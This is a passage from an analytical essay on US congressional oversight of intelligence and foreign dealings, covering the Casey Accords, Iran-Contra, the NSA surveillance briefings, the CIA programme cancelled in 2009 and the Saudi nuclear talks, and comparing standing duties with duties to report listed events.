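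The House committee learned of the mining five weeks before the Senate committee did, under the same law. *Playing Games*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, claimed that House members had begun "asking the right questions" in January, while Goldwater twice agreed to postpone the Senate's meeting. This is thin evidence, but it fits the experience with atomic energy, where how much officials volunteered depended on how much the committee demanded.

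The legal dispute was about the listed events in the combined duty. Goldwater argued that every CIA operation abroad was a significant anticipated activity under the Act, so the agency had to report the mining beforehand. The agency's best reply was that the mining belonged to a programme whose finding the committee had already seen. Moynihan answered that if the action was important enough for the president to approve, it was important enough for the committee to hear about first.

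### What Casey agreed to report

The committee responded by asking for a longer list. On 6 June 1984, with Reagan's approval, Casey signed written procedures with Goldwater and Moynihan that became known as the "Casey Accords", according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). They established that a new finding was not the only thing that counted as significant. Casey had to give prior notice of a step within an existing programme if it was significant because of factors such as these:

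- its political sensitivity
- its potential for adverse consequences
- its effect on the scope of the programme
- the involvement of US personnel
- approval by the president, or by anyone more senior than routine work required

The mining would have met almost any of these tests. The committee also agreed to tell Casey which kinds of activity it wanted to hear about in each programme, and the CIA agreed to brief the committee every year on all covert operations.

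The first annual briefing took place on 11 September 1984. In October newspapers revealed that the CIA had produced a manual for the contras on psychological warfare, which included advice on using violence for political ends. Readers could take some passages as calls for assassination, which Reagan's executive order prohibited. The committee had not known about the manual, and Goldwater had to write to Casey for a "full briefing". The committee also found that, because of delays, it might not receive notice of significant activities until after they had begun, so Casey agreed to fixed time limits.

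Withholding the truth about the mining hurt the officials who wanted the programme. In October 1984 Congress stopped funding the contras' war until at least the end of February 1985, and required both chambers to vote again before funding could resume. The House had opposed the programme for some time, but the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought that poor supervision had "certainly contributed" to the cutoff.

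The committee and the CIA began to review the procedures in 1985 and signed an addendum on 17 June 1986. The addendum required notice of the first decision to supply significant military equipment in a paramilitary programme, and of any significant change in the equipment or in American involvement. It also required notice of any covert action in which a foreign country took part in an unusual way, or in which an agency joined the one that the president had put in charge. At Casey's request, it acknowledged that the 1980 Act allowed for "possible exceptional circumstances".

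The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Activities* (1989) records that Casey had been withholding the Iran finding for five months when he signed this addendum. The addendum's new list described much of what he was concealing, because Israel had taken part in the arms sales and National Security Council staff were running them from the White House.

### A finding that nobody reported

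The Reagan administration sold arms to Iran to improve relations with some Iranian officials, gain intelligence about the country's politics, and secure the release of Americans held hostage in Lebanon. The government's public policy was not to allow arms exports to Iran. Israel shipped the first American-made missiles in 1985, and that November CIA officers gave the organisers the name of an airline the agency secretly owned.

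John McMahon, Casey's deputy, was angry when he heard. Cinquegrana's *Dancing in the Dark* quotes his testimony, in which he recalled telling his staff, "damn it, we can't do that without a Finding". On 5 December 1985 Reagan signed a finding meant to approve what the CIA had already done. John Poindexter, his national security adviser, later destroyed it. Reagan signed another finding on 17 January 1986, authorising further sales and telling Casey not to report it to Congress until the president directed otherwise.

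The trigger worked inside the CIA, at least in part, because officers wanted a presidential finding to protect them from acting without authority. They had no such reason to want Congress to see it, since in practice the president's signature gave them that protection.

The Iran operation became public on 3 November 1986, when the Lebanese magazine *Ash-Shiraa* revealed that Robert McFarlane, Poindexter's predecessor, had travelled secretly to Tehran. Members of the Senate committee learned about the affair from the press. Casey testified to them on 21 November, ten months after the second finding. Four days later the attorney general announced that money from the arms sales had gone to the contras, whose military funding Congress had stopped in 1984.

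The committee stated that in 1985 and 1986 it had received detailed reports on covert action programmes before they began, except for the Iran sales. It could vouch only for the programmes it knew about, but that is still a fairly good record despite the serious breach over Iran. Officials also had most reason to hide the Iran sales, which contradicted public policy and were opposed by the secretaries of state and defense.

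Casey insisted to members that Reagan had not been obliged to inform them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Angry After Iran Briefing*. Congressional sources told the newspaper that officials had long suspected that the committee's two leaders, Leahy and the Republican David Durenberger, could not keep secrets from the press. A leak might have cost hostages their lives. But Durenberger and Leahy wrote to Reagan that he had accepted the enormous risk of sending McFarlane to Tehran, yet stayed silent because of the "comparatively minor risks" of informing congressional leaders. The evidence against the committees was also weaker than officials believed. In November 1985 Casey had accused them of leaking a story that turned out to be based on material they did not have.

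### How long is "timely"?

On 17 December 1986 the Justice Department gave the attorney general a legal opinion defending the delay. The opinion, *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986), concluded that "timely" meant as soon as the president judged that telling the committees would not interfere with the operation's success. On this reading, the president had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify them.

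The lawyers argued that the Constitution gives the president wide power over foreign affairs and that secret diplomacy is at the core of this power. They relied heavily on *Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 case in which the Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. Courts try to read statutes in ways that avoid constitutional doubts, and any fixed deadline would raise such doubts because some operations would take longer. The lawyers therefore interpreted the vague word in the president's favour.

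Their practical argument was better. Congress had accepted that a president might sometimes withhold notice before an operation began. If the need for secrecy could justify that, it could also justify silence during the operation, because a leak in the fourth month could do as much harm as one the day before the start.

But the history of the 1980 Act supported the opposite view. Senator Walter Huddleston, its sponsor, had told the Senate that a president might claim constitutional authority to withhold prior notice but could not claim "the identical authority to withhold timely notice". The opinion quoted him but argued that his view did not settle the matter. Turner had testified that agencies should generally tell Congress at the outset about activities that would take a long time, and the lawyers replied that he had only said "generally". They acknowledged in a footnote that they had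 written under "urgent time pressures" and had not tried to analyse both sides fully.

Colby had asked for enough flexibility to answer a cable within three hours, but the Justice Department's reading allowed a president to tell Congress nothing for years, as long as he believed that disclosure would harm the operation. It also left that judgement to the president, who had the most to lose from notice. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence replied that Congress had certainly not expected a president to call a ten-month delay timely. It said that if the administration had briefed the committee, members would have learned that two cabinet secretaries opposed the sales and might have persuaded Reagan to cancel or change them. Nobody can know whether they would have succeeded, but the committee had helped to change the Nicaragua finding in 1983.

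In a footnote to the opinion, the lawyers called "fully and currently informed" the "more precise phrase", because the Senate committee had explained in 1980 that it required notice without delay. Here the standing duty had the clearer deadline, contrary to what supporters of duties to report listed events usually expect, because Congress had not set a specific number of hours or days for reporting those events.

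### The 1991 Act

The majority on the congressional committees that investigated the Iran-Contra affair blamed "the failure of individuals to observe the law" rather than gaps in the law. Conner argues in *Intelligence Oversight* that the 1991 Act therefore gave a statutory basis to reporting rules that were already established.

Many senators still wanted a firm deadline. In 1988 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence proposed a bill that put the duty to inform directly on the president. Best (1996) reports in *Covert Action* that attempts to require notice before every covert action, or within 48 hours, failed. In October 1989 sources told the Los Angeles Times that senators and President George H. W. Bush had agreed on an arrangement without the 48-hour rule (*White House, Senators Said to Agree on Covert Policy*).

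Both chambers passed a new oversight bill in 1990, but Bush refused to sign it. He objected mainly to a sentence that treated any request for a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action as a covert action itself. This would have prevented the government from avoiding the rules by asking somebody else to do the work. Bush said the sentence was too vague and might discourage American diplomats and foreign governments from talking frankly. Congress changed the wording, and the new version became law in August 1991.

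| | 1974 | 1980 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | President | Director of Central Intelligence and agency heads; president for late notices | President, as well as the Director and agency heads |
| Who receives reports | Up to eight committees | The two intelligence committees | The two intelligence committees |
| What the duty covers | CIA covert operations | All intelligence activities; each CIA covert operation always reportable | All intelligence activities; findings and significant changes always reportable, whichever agency acts |
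| When notice of a covert action is due | "In a timely fashion" | Beforehand, or "in a timely fashion" with reasons | Beforehand, or "in a timely fashion" with reasons |

Several of the changes were responses to the two scandals. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president must ensure that the committees are kept fully and currently informed. In 1986 that duty had been Casey's, and Reagan had ordered him to stay silent. The president must also ensure that any illegal intelligence activity is reported "promptly". The Senate committee accepted in its report that the time for reporting starts only once the executive branch has confirmed a probable violation, so officials still have some control over when it starts.

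The rules for findings became stricter too. The U.S. Code now requires a finding to be in writing. If there is no time for that, someone must record the president's decision when it is made and turn the record into a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve anything that has already happened, as Reagan's finding of December 1985 was supposed to do. It must name every agency that takes a significant part and state whether outsiders will, and it cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or of any statute. These rules apply to the whole government, so a president cannot avoid them by running an operation from the White House. (Congress also defined covert action in statute for the first time, and left out traditional military activities.)

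Congress responded to the harbour mining with a separate rule that requires the president to notify the committees of any significant change in a covert action, and of any significant undertaking under an existing finding, in the same way as a new finding. Casey had accepted much of this in 1984, but only in an agreement with one Senate committee. In 2010, Congress added a list of factors for the president to consider when deciding whether an undertaking is significant, such as the risk to life and the likely damage to diplomatic relations if the undertaking became public (see the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*). Under these rules, an official could not easily describe mining a foreign harbour as routine work under an old finding.

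Congress also removed the condition about constitutional powers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991 for the Intelligence Activities* (1991) explained that such language might leave doubt about what Congress wanted "and thus invite evasion". Congress kept a narrower version of the condition about protecting secrets. The law also bars officials from withholding information on the ground that giving it to the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure.

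The deadline was the one important matter that Congress left open, keeping the words "in a timely fashion" in the law. Negotiators from the two chambers wrote in their report, the House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991), that "timely" meant "within a few days". They also printed a letter in which Bush said he expected to give notice within a few days in the rare cases where he had not given it beforehand, but would base any longer delay on his constitutional authority. According to Cumming, the negotiators conceded that they could not rule out such a claim by statute.

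This is still an improvement on 1986, when Reagan's lawyers could argue that a ten-month delay in notifying Congress complied with the statute. To delay longer than a few days, a president who followed Bush's letter would have to admit that the statute required earlier notice and claim a power to override it. But the letter was one president's undertaking, and his successors could read the statute differently.

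### What each design caught

The finding requirement put the Nicaragua programme before the Senate committee in September 1983, when members could still influence it. It did not bring the mining to the committee's attention, because the CIA treated the mining as part of a programme it had already reported. Reporting duties triggered by the start of a programme usually have this weakness, because officials report the plan when it looks most respectable and the unwelcome facts emerge later.

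The standing duty covered the mining from the start. Because of it, the House committee received a briefing, and the Senate committee later received one obscure sentence. The duty may have helped a little even in the Senate, because a more suspicious listener could have asked about that sentence. But nobody had agreed on what "fully informed" required, so Casey could claim that he had complied. That claim became harder to make once the committee had a list of steps that had to be reported.

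Neither the standing duty nor the duty to report listed events led to the Iran arms sales being disclosed to Congress. Both duties plainly applied, and the president decided to obey neither. The duty to report listed events did make the breach much easier to prove afterwards, because the finding was signed and dated and the committee could count the months that passed without a report. With only a standing duty, the argument would have been about whether a diplomatic initiative was an intelligence activity at all, and the Justice Department did describe the sales as part of a "secret diplomatic effort".

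Better wording can do little about a president willing to claim a constitutional right not to inform Congress, but spending conditions might do more. In April 1984 the Senate passed a bill that put $14 million of the extra $21 million for Nicaragua into a CIA reserve, which the agency could spend only if it obeyed the notice rules. This condition would have worked like the waiting periods in atomic energy law. The Senate dropped the plan in July after a deadlock with the House, which did not want to fund the programme on any terms. In its 1986 opinion the Justice Department denied that Congress could use spending conditions to limit the president's constitutional discretion in foreign affairs.

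## Secret surveillance and CIA programmes after 2001

After 11 September 2001, two secret programmes showed the limits of the combined duty that Congress had rewritten ten years earlier. The NSA eavesdropped inside the United States without court orders, and the White House let the agency brief only a few members of Congress. The CIA began a counterterrorism programme and did not tell the intelligence committees about it until June 2009. The NSA programme is the more instructive failure because officials could claim throughout that they were informing Congress.

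### Seventeen briefings in four years

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government normally needed an order from a special court to eavesdrop inside the country for intelligence purposes. On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to act without one. The agency could intercept messages entering or leaving the United States if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party was linked to al-Qaeda. It also collected telephone and internet metadata in bulk (records of who contacted whom and when, but not the content), according to the *NSA IG Report*, a leaked 2009 draft by the agency's Office of the Inspector General.

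Bush renewed the authorisation about every 45 days, each time recording that he meant to inform appropriate members of Congress "as soon as I judge" that national defence allowed it. The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which Congress ordered from the Inspectors General of the DOJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, gives the dates and number of the briefings. The first, on 25 October 2001, was for four people, the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The NSA held 17 briefings for members of Congress before newspapers revealed part of the programme in December 2005. That is about one every three months, roughly half as often as Bush renewed the programme.

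Almost all of these briefings were for the committees' leaders alone. Emptywheel's blog post *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008) identifies one exception, on 10 March 2004, when the administration briefed a wider group. According to the post, only three members outside the Gang of Eight learned of the programme before the press did: Tom DeLay, then the House majority leader, and Senators Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, who led the subcommittee that funded defence.

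Members who attended said the administration had forbidden them to tell colleagues, including other members of their own committees. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's vice chairman, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in July 2003 that he could not fully evaluate the programme because he could not consult staff or a lawyer.

Bush later said that the members had been free to express approval or disapproval. Cumming recounts that two who had voiced concerns disputed this, while others could not recall anyone objecting. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA until 2005, told the inspectors general that nobody in Congress had suggested stopping the surveillance. These accounts may not conflict much, because a member without a lawyer or technical adviser can express unease in a briefing but would find it hard to argue that a programme is illegal.

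The programme had a serious legal problem. Until May 2003 one lawyer, John Yoo, handled the Justice Department's advice on whether it was lawful. His successors read his opinions and found that he had ignored a section of the 1978 Act that allowed eavesdropping without a court order for only 15 days after a declaration of war. Yoo had argued that the Act did not apply to wartime operations. James Comey, who became deputy attorney general in December 2003, told investigators he was particularly concerned that this reasoning meant ignoring an act of Congress "without full congressional notification".

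In March 2004 the Justice Department would not certify the programme, so the White House counsel signed the renewal in place of the attorney general. Hayden, the head of the NSA, decided to continue the programme. He gave the NSA Office of the Inspector General three reasons, one of which was that the members he had briefed on 10 March were supportive. Those few members had been briefed in secret and without advice. Limited notice can therefore do a legislature more harm than no notice, because it gives officials political cover while leaving most members unable to object. About a week later Bush withdrew permission for the bulk collection of internet metadata, which the Justice Department's lawyers had found unlawful. The NSA resumed the collection in July under a court order.

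The full committees learned about the programme from the press, and the administration then resisted briefing them for five months. It relented on 17 May 2006, the day before the Senate committee's hearing on Hayden's nomination to run the CIA. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, had argued that members could not do their job at the hearing without knowing about the programme, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given*. Senators on the atomic energy committee had used a confirmation in a similar way in 1958.

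A list declassified that day showed 30 briefings since 2001, none attended by more than a dozen members. Fox News' *Intel Panels Hear From NSA Director* reported that 31 members had made 95 visits in total. If 17 of the 30 briefings came before the leak, the other 13 took place in the five months after it.

### Whether the full committees had a right to know

The legal case against the administration needed no secret evidence. Cumming set it out in January 2006, within weeks of the leak, and it has four steps:

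1. The law requires officials to keep "the congressional intelligence committees" fully and currently informed of all intelligence activities. That means the committees, and not only their leaders.
2. For a covert action, the president may limit notice to the Gang of Eight if this is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests". The law gives no such permission for other activities.
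3. The legal definition of covert action leaves out activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, and the NSA was acquiring intelligence.
4. The administration therefore owed the information to every member of both committees.

Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, had argued in a letter to Bush on 4 January that the Gang of Eight procedure applied only to covert actions. Congress had restricted limited notice to such actions in 1991, so the procedure did not cover intelligence collection. Its negotiators expected presidents to use limited notice only when an action was so sensitive, or so dangerous to those involved, that as few people as possible should know. They didn't define "extraordinary circumstances", so the president seems to decide alone whether they exist. The NSA usually briefed an even smaller group, the four committee leaders. Officials call this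 a "Gang of Four" notification, and the Congressional Research Service found no basis for it in statute or the committees' rules.

The administration's best reply relied on the opening words of the duty, which require officials to inform the committees "to the extent consistent with due regard for the protection from unauthorized disclosure" of secrets about sensitive sources and methods, or of "other exceptionally sensitive matters". Every additional person who knows a secret adds some risk of a leak. If al-Qaeda's members learned that the NSA was intercepting their calls, they might stop making them. On this view, even a general discussion of the programme could reveal the method, so due regard for protecting it meant telling very few people.

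The Senate committee's report on the 1980 Act accepted that "in extremely rare circumstances" officials might decide not to pass on "certain sensitive aspects of operations or collection programs". The committee gave the clause the same meaning when Congress rewrote the law in 1991. Cumming points out that this language lets officials withhold parts of a programme but does not mention hiding that the programme exists. An official could reasonably have relied on it to withhold, say, the name of a telephone company helping the NSA, but it is much harder to read it as permission to keep most of both committees ignorant of a programme for more than four years.

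The administration could also appeal to custom, which was probably its stronger argument. Committee leaders of both parties had accepted limited briefings on some intelligence activities for years. Robert Litt, general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence under the next president, defended the practice at a hearing transcribed in the House Intelligence Committee's *Congressional Notification* (2009). He said the executive branch read the due regard clause as giving it discretion over how and whom to brief, but not whether to brief. He also said that a practice of limited briefings had developed that both sides "more or less tolerated".

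Letting officials choose whom they inform removes most of the force of a standing duty, because they can satisfy it by telling four people who cannot repeat what they hear.

The members could perhaps have ignored the ban. Cumming found no law barring committee leaders from telling their members what they had learned, and both committees' rules gave every member access to all "papers" and other material that the committee received. Ordinarily, the executive writes to a committee's leaders, who share the letter with the other members, but an oral briefing may leave no paper to share. Litt warned the hearing that the executive might stop giving limited briefings if Congress insisted on sharing them, and that Congress might then refuse to fund the activity. He thought the two branches should compromise instead. Anna Eshoo, who chaired one of the two subcommittees holding the hearing, pointed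 out that the law sets no penalty for failing to inform Congress.

### The programme that Panetta cancelled

On 23 June 2009, four months after becoming CIA director, Leon Panetta first heard of a secret counterterrorism programme dating from 2001. He cancelled it and briefed both intelligence committees the next day. Newspapers soon reported that it was a plan to capture or kill al-Qaeda leaders.

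Seven Democrats on the House committee wrote to Panetta that, by his own testimony, top CIA officials had "concealed significant actions from all members of Congress". In a letter quoted in Roll Call's *Intelligence Democrats Panetta Testified That CIA Misled Congress* (2009), the committee's chairman, Silvestre Reyes, concluded from this disclosure and another recent one that officials had misled the committee and, at least once, "affirmatively lied" to it.

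One of two explanations for the silence is that officials thought the programme too undeveloped to report. Panetta, in *Time for Congress, CIA to move on*, called it "never fully operational" and said that in seven years it had not taken a single terrorist off the street. The law requires notice of a significant "anticipated" activity. Litt argued at the House hearing that an activity is anticipated only once there is some commitment to carry it out, so an agency need not report every idea that somebody explores.

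Litt had a point, since a committee told about every idea would soon stop reading the reports. Yet the programme had existed in some form for nearly eight years. Adam Schiff, then a member of the House committee, asked whether significant spending on a plan would require notice even before anyone had decided to go ahead. Litt thought it would. He also agreed that the risk of exposure could be a reason to give notice, and that concrete steps towards a decision could require it, depending on the steps. Eshoo objected that the word "operational" does not appear in the statute.

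The other explanation is that somebody ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. CBS News' *Cheney Linked to Concealing CIA Project* relayed a New York Times report that Cheney had told the CIA to keep the programme from Congress. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, said that "instructions were given not to brief Congress", according to The Nation's *CIA’s Panetta Owes Pelosi an Admission and an Apology*. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney linked to secrecy of CIA program* reported that the CIA had opened an internal inquiry into decisions by a series of senior officials to withhold the information.

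The public evidence does not establish that anyone at the time judged the programme too undeveloped to report. Officials made that argument afterwards, and even they were not fully committed to it. Panetta wrote that the CIA had not shared the information "appropriately", and Litt said that both Panetta and Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, might have briefed the committees earlier. An instruction not to brief Congress would also make more sense if somebody thought the programme might otherwise be reportable. Both explanations could still be true, because an official ordered to stay silent will find it convenient to believe that there is nothing to report.

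The investigation by the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence did not publicly settle the matter. It covered Panetta's programme and "any past decision or direction to withhold information", among other subjects. Committee staff interviewed more than 35 people and obtained documents from all 16 intelligence agencies, but the final report is classified. Reyes disclosed that there were sixteen failures and that in several cases "certain individuals" had fallen short of their agencies' standards, but little else. He did not say who they were, or whether anyone had broken the law over the CIA programme.

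Democrats led the inquiry, and Republicans on the committee doubted its value. Jeff Miller, the senior Republican on one subcommittee, called it vague and ill-conceived. But he was angry about one of the inquiry's other subjects, a CIA programme in Peru that had led to the deaths of two Americans, Veronica and Charity Bowers, in a missionary plane. The CIA's inspector general had found that officers deliberately misled Congress about the programme. Litt said he knew of no other substantiated case of deliberate deception.

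The hearing also produced some evidence of ordinary misjudgement. In 2009 Blair had every agency review how it notified Congress. According to Litt, some agencies found a couple of matters that they had decided not to report and now thought they should have. He described these as isolated cases, though the agencies were checking their own decisions. Michael Conaway, a Republican member, cited some 800 briefings and 500 written notices in less than a year, but said he was not persuaded that this volume meant quality. A former CIA officer writing for the Hoover Institution blamed much of the difficulty on the "vaguely-couched" terms of the law, and recalled that the agency "never seemed to get it quite right". The officer also thought that candour about bad news protected the CIA from later attack. If so, officials have a selfish reason to comply with a standing duty, but only when they expect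 the news to come out.

### What Congress changed in 2010

Members of both parties had earlier agreed on a simpler approach, which Mac Thornberry, a Republican on the House committee, described at the 2009 hearing. Administrations would have had to brief the full committees unless the chairman and senior minority member agreed to a smaller audience, so Congress would have decided when secrecy justified an exception. Democrats replaced this with a provision that drew a veto threat from the Obama administration. Litt said one reason was that the bill demanded extensive disclosure of legal advice and internal deliberations.

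The compromise became law in October 2010 as part of that year's intelligence authorisation act. It left the president in control of the Gang of Eight procedure but added three conditions. A president who limits notice of a covert action must give the eight members a written statement of reasons. At least every 180 days while the limit lasts, the president must either open the notice to all members of both committees or give the eight a new statement of why the limit is still essential. The president must also tell every committee member that a limited notice exists and describe its subject in general terms, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow.

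The last condition probably matters most. Before 2010 an ordinary committee member might not know there was anything to ask about. A member who knows that the leaders have received a secret notice can press them, question officials, or threaten to hold up a budget. The periodic review also helps, because someone has to justify the secrecy again after the emergency has passed. But the review is weak because the president writes the justification and no one outside the White House has to accept it.

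None of these conditions would have applied to the NSA programme, because they cover only notices about covert action. In the section on other intelligence activities, the only change that the U.S. Code records for 2010 is a requirement to give the committees the legal basis for an activity if they ask. Such a requirement would have been very useful in 2002, but only the few members who knew about the NSA programme could have asked. Congress did strengthen the argument against the administration's reading, since it has now regulated limited notice in detail for covert action and still not permitted it for anything else. But the due regard clause remains in place, and a future president could repeat what Bush did and cite the same clause.

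### Whether a listed trigger would have worked

The reporting duty then in force already listed significant anticipated activities, but it left officials to decide which activities qualified. A duty to report a more precisely defined event might have worked better, depending on which event Congress chose.

| Possible trigger | NSA surveillance | CIA programme |
|---|---|---|
| An operation begins | October 2001 | Probably never |
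| The president signs or renews an authorisation | October 2001, then about every 45 days | Unclear |
| Spending passes a set amount | Probably | Depends on the amount |
| The Justice Department declines to certify a programme | March 2004 | No |

The most obvious trigger, a rule requiring notice when an operation begins, would have missed the CIA programme because it never quite became an operation. The standing duty covered it better. A spending threshold might also have caught it. Litt warned that no single figure would suit both the agency that runs spy satellites and the State Department's small intelligence office, but Congress could set a different figure for each agency. A periodic report might have been simpler. Panetta ran the CIA for four months without knowing about the programme, so he could not have reported it. Blair was already recommending that agency heads regularly ask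 their senior staff about anything Congress ought to hear, and a fixed reporting date would have forced a director to do so.

The NSA programme would have set off almost any sensible reporting trigger, and the signed renewals would have made a breach as easy to prove as Reagan's failure to report his Iran finding. But the administration did give notice, to recipients it had chosen, so a trigger would have helped only if it had required notice to the full committees and left out the due regard clause. Even then Bush might not have complied. Yoo had advised that Congress could not restrict the president's "inherent constitutional powers" to gather intelligence against attack, and a president who accepted that advice about eavesdropping would probably have accepted it about reporting too.

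Congress has since made restricting access to a programme a trigger for reporting. Under a law of March 2022, an intelligence agency may not set up a "controlled access program", which restricts information to a named group of people, until it has notified the intelligence and appropriations committees and the party leaders. The trigger is well chosen because the programmes that officials most want to hide usually need such restrictions. The NSA programme, for example, had its own secret compartment from early on. But the U.S. Code defines controlled access programs as ones created or managed under a particular intelligence directive, so a president who sets up a programme by personal order could claim that it falls outside the definition.

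Another option is to have someone other than the responsible officials check for omissions. After agencies failed to report a covert action and called the failure an oversight, the House committee proposed that the CIA's inspector general audit every covert action programme at least once every three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Such audits might have uncovered the CIA's counterterrorism programme well before 2009. They would have been less useful against a determined White House, which kept the surveillance programme from the NSA's own inspector general until August 2002.

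## Nuclear technology, arms and intelligence for foreign partners: the two designs side by side

In most of the cases, one programme fell under one law, so it is hard to separate the effect of the law's wording from that of the people involved. Two sets of dealings with foreign partners come closer to allowing a comparison. From 2017 to 2020, the first Trump administration discussed nuclear power with Saudi Arabia under a standing duty to inform Congress, while selling it weapons under a duty to report sales above set dollar amounts. Between 2023 and 2026, members of Congress also compared what they heard about the withholding of intelligence with what they heard about the withholding of weapons from a partner at war.

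In both comparisons, the duties to report listed events produced notice more dependably, but the subjects differed too much for the wording to explain the whole difference. Better evidence came in November 2025, when officials told Congress in writing about the weak points of the Saudi nuclear agreement because a listed event required them to.

### Nuclear talks with Saudi Arabia

A US company may not export reactor components or certain nuclear materials until the US government has a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government, known as a "123 agreement" after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that governs it. Saudi Arabia had wanted reactors for years and invited bids in October 2017. Some members of Congress worried that this might lead to nuclear weapons. In March 2018, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that Saudi Arabia would develop a nuclear bomb if Iran did.

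Members wanted two safeguards that the Act doesn't require. One is an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information and access to more places. The other is the "gold standard", a promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, both of which can yield material for weapons.

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act uses both designs. Before there is a text, section 123e imposes a standing duty on the president to keep the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Foreign Relations committees "fully and currently informed of any initiative or negotiations" towards an agreement. Completing the agreement triggers a separate duty to submit it to those committees for at least 30 days of continuous session and then to Congress for another 60. Congress can block the agreement by enacting a joint resolution.

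In March 2019, Senators Robert Menendez, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the executive branch for Congress, to audit the U.S.-Saudi nuclear cooperation talks (Bugos, *GAO Seeks Light on Nuclear Cooperation Talks*, 2020). GAO's *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation* (2020) is a rare attempt by an outside body to check whether officials had obeyed a standing duty.

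The auditors began in May 2019 by asking the State Department, the Energy Department and the National Security Council for basic facts, such as the dates of meetings with Saudi officials and who attended. They received very little information. The Energy Department answered questions about export licences. The State Department sent a list of congressional briefings in January 2020, after reading a draft of the audit, but would not discuss what officials had said at the briefings. The National Security Council supplied nothing of substance.

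GAO therefore narrowed its questions and interviewed more than 30 other people, including former officials, industry representatives, and eight current or former staff of the two committees. It found interviewees by asking people to suggest others. This method can over-represent people with a grievance, though the committee staff came from both parties.

GAO identified two briefings for the committees named in section 123e. State Department officials briefed staff of both committees on 13 December 2017 and staff of the House committee on 24 January 2018. Formal negotiations with Saudi Arabia took place in London that March. As far as GAO could tell, neither committee received another briefing until more than a year later. In May 2019 the State Department briefed the House Oversight Committee, which was investigating private lobbying for nuclear exports, but section 123e does not name that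 committee. The department said that Saudi Arabia might also have come up at more general briefings, such as those in July and November 2019.

Officials had a lot to report. The National Security Council held at least seven meetings about nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia between March 2017 and January 2018. A trade mission followed in April 2018, after the London talks, and Energy Secretary Rick Perry met the Saudi energy minister in September and December. Besides the formal negotiations, GAO identified eight contacts in which the two governments discussed nuclear cooperation and five more in which they may have. It could not say whether the list was complete.

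Committee staff learned what they could from newspapers and the nuclear industry. One learned of the London talks from a press article a few days beforehand. Another told GAO that since late 2017 the agencies had given Congress information only in response to "forceful measures", such as holds on nominations or legislation. (A hold is a senator's notice of objection, which can delay a vote.) At least five of the staff said that agencies used to brief the committees regularly without being forced to, although one thought the information had been inadequate then too.

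Holds resemble the pressure that senators on the atomic energy committee applied at a 1958 confirmation. They work only when a senator can delay something the administration wants.

The officials' reasons for saying so little contradicted each other. They told one committee aide that they did not have to tell the committee anything because the United States was not in negotiations with Saudi Arabia. In September 2019 an assistant secretary of state told a hearing that he could not go into details because negotiations were ongoing. Neither reason fits section 123e, which covers any "initiative" as well as negotiations and has no exception for talks in progress. But the Act doesn't define "negotiations", and officials told GAO that a meeting without the State Department present could not count as a negotiation. On that reading, the energy secretary could discuss reactors with a Saudi minister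 without negotiating.

Negotiators have a legitimate reason for caution, because telling Congress what they are prepared to concede risks revealing it to the other side. A closed briefing would meet most of that concern. The committees also most needed to hear about the concession while they could still influence it. In May 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told the Senate committee that the administration wanted a gold-standard agreement. In September 2019 Perry wrote to the Saudi energy minister asking for a weaker commitment, to forgo enrichment and reprocessing for the term of the agreement. Bloomberg reported parts of the letter at the time, according to Bugos. The State Department would not tell GAO whether it had authorised the letter.

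After a year's work, GAO could not determine whether the agencies had kept the committees "fully and currently informed". The State Department said it had consistently provided information. GAO replied that the evidence it had received did not support this, but it did not conclude that the agencies had breached their duty. The agencies had withheld the content of the briefings, so nobody outside could judge how full they were. Some former staff said the phrase could be interpreted broadly. Officials have little to fear from breaking a duty if Congress's own auditor cannot tell whether they have broken it.

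### Seven technology licences

The Energy Department separately authorises companies to give foreign customers nuclear know-how, such as blueprints and manuals. These "Part 810" authorisations, named after the relevant regulations, usually don't need a 123 agreement. Perry signed seven for Saudi Arabia between December 2017 and February 2019, six of them after the January 2018 briefing. One was dated 18 October 2018, sixteen days after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

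Members of Congress then spent several months trying to find out what the authorisations contained. *KSA and Part 810* (Hibbs, 2019) explains that they began asking after learning that people had urged President Trump to back a plan to export nuclear plants, which White House staff had warned might involve a conflict of interest. People whom House Democrats described as whistleblowers had told Congress about questionable activities in and around the White House. As with the Fermi reactor letter in 1956, insiders told Congress something that the responsible officials had not.

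Hibbs argued that two standing duties applied. One was section 123e. The other, which descends from the 1946 Act, was the energy secretary's broader duty to keep Congress informed of the department's activities. Hibbs thought the language "abundantly straightforward". He wrote that the department had the authority to grant the authorisations without congressional review, but still had to tell Congress what was in them. It could protect the companies' trade secrets by asking members to keep the details confidential.

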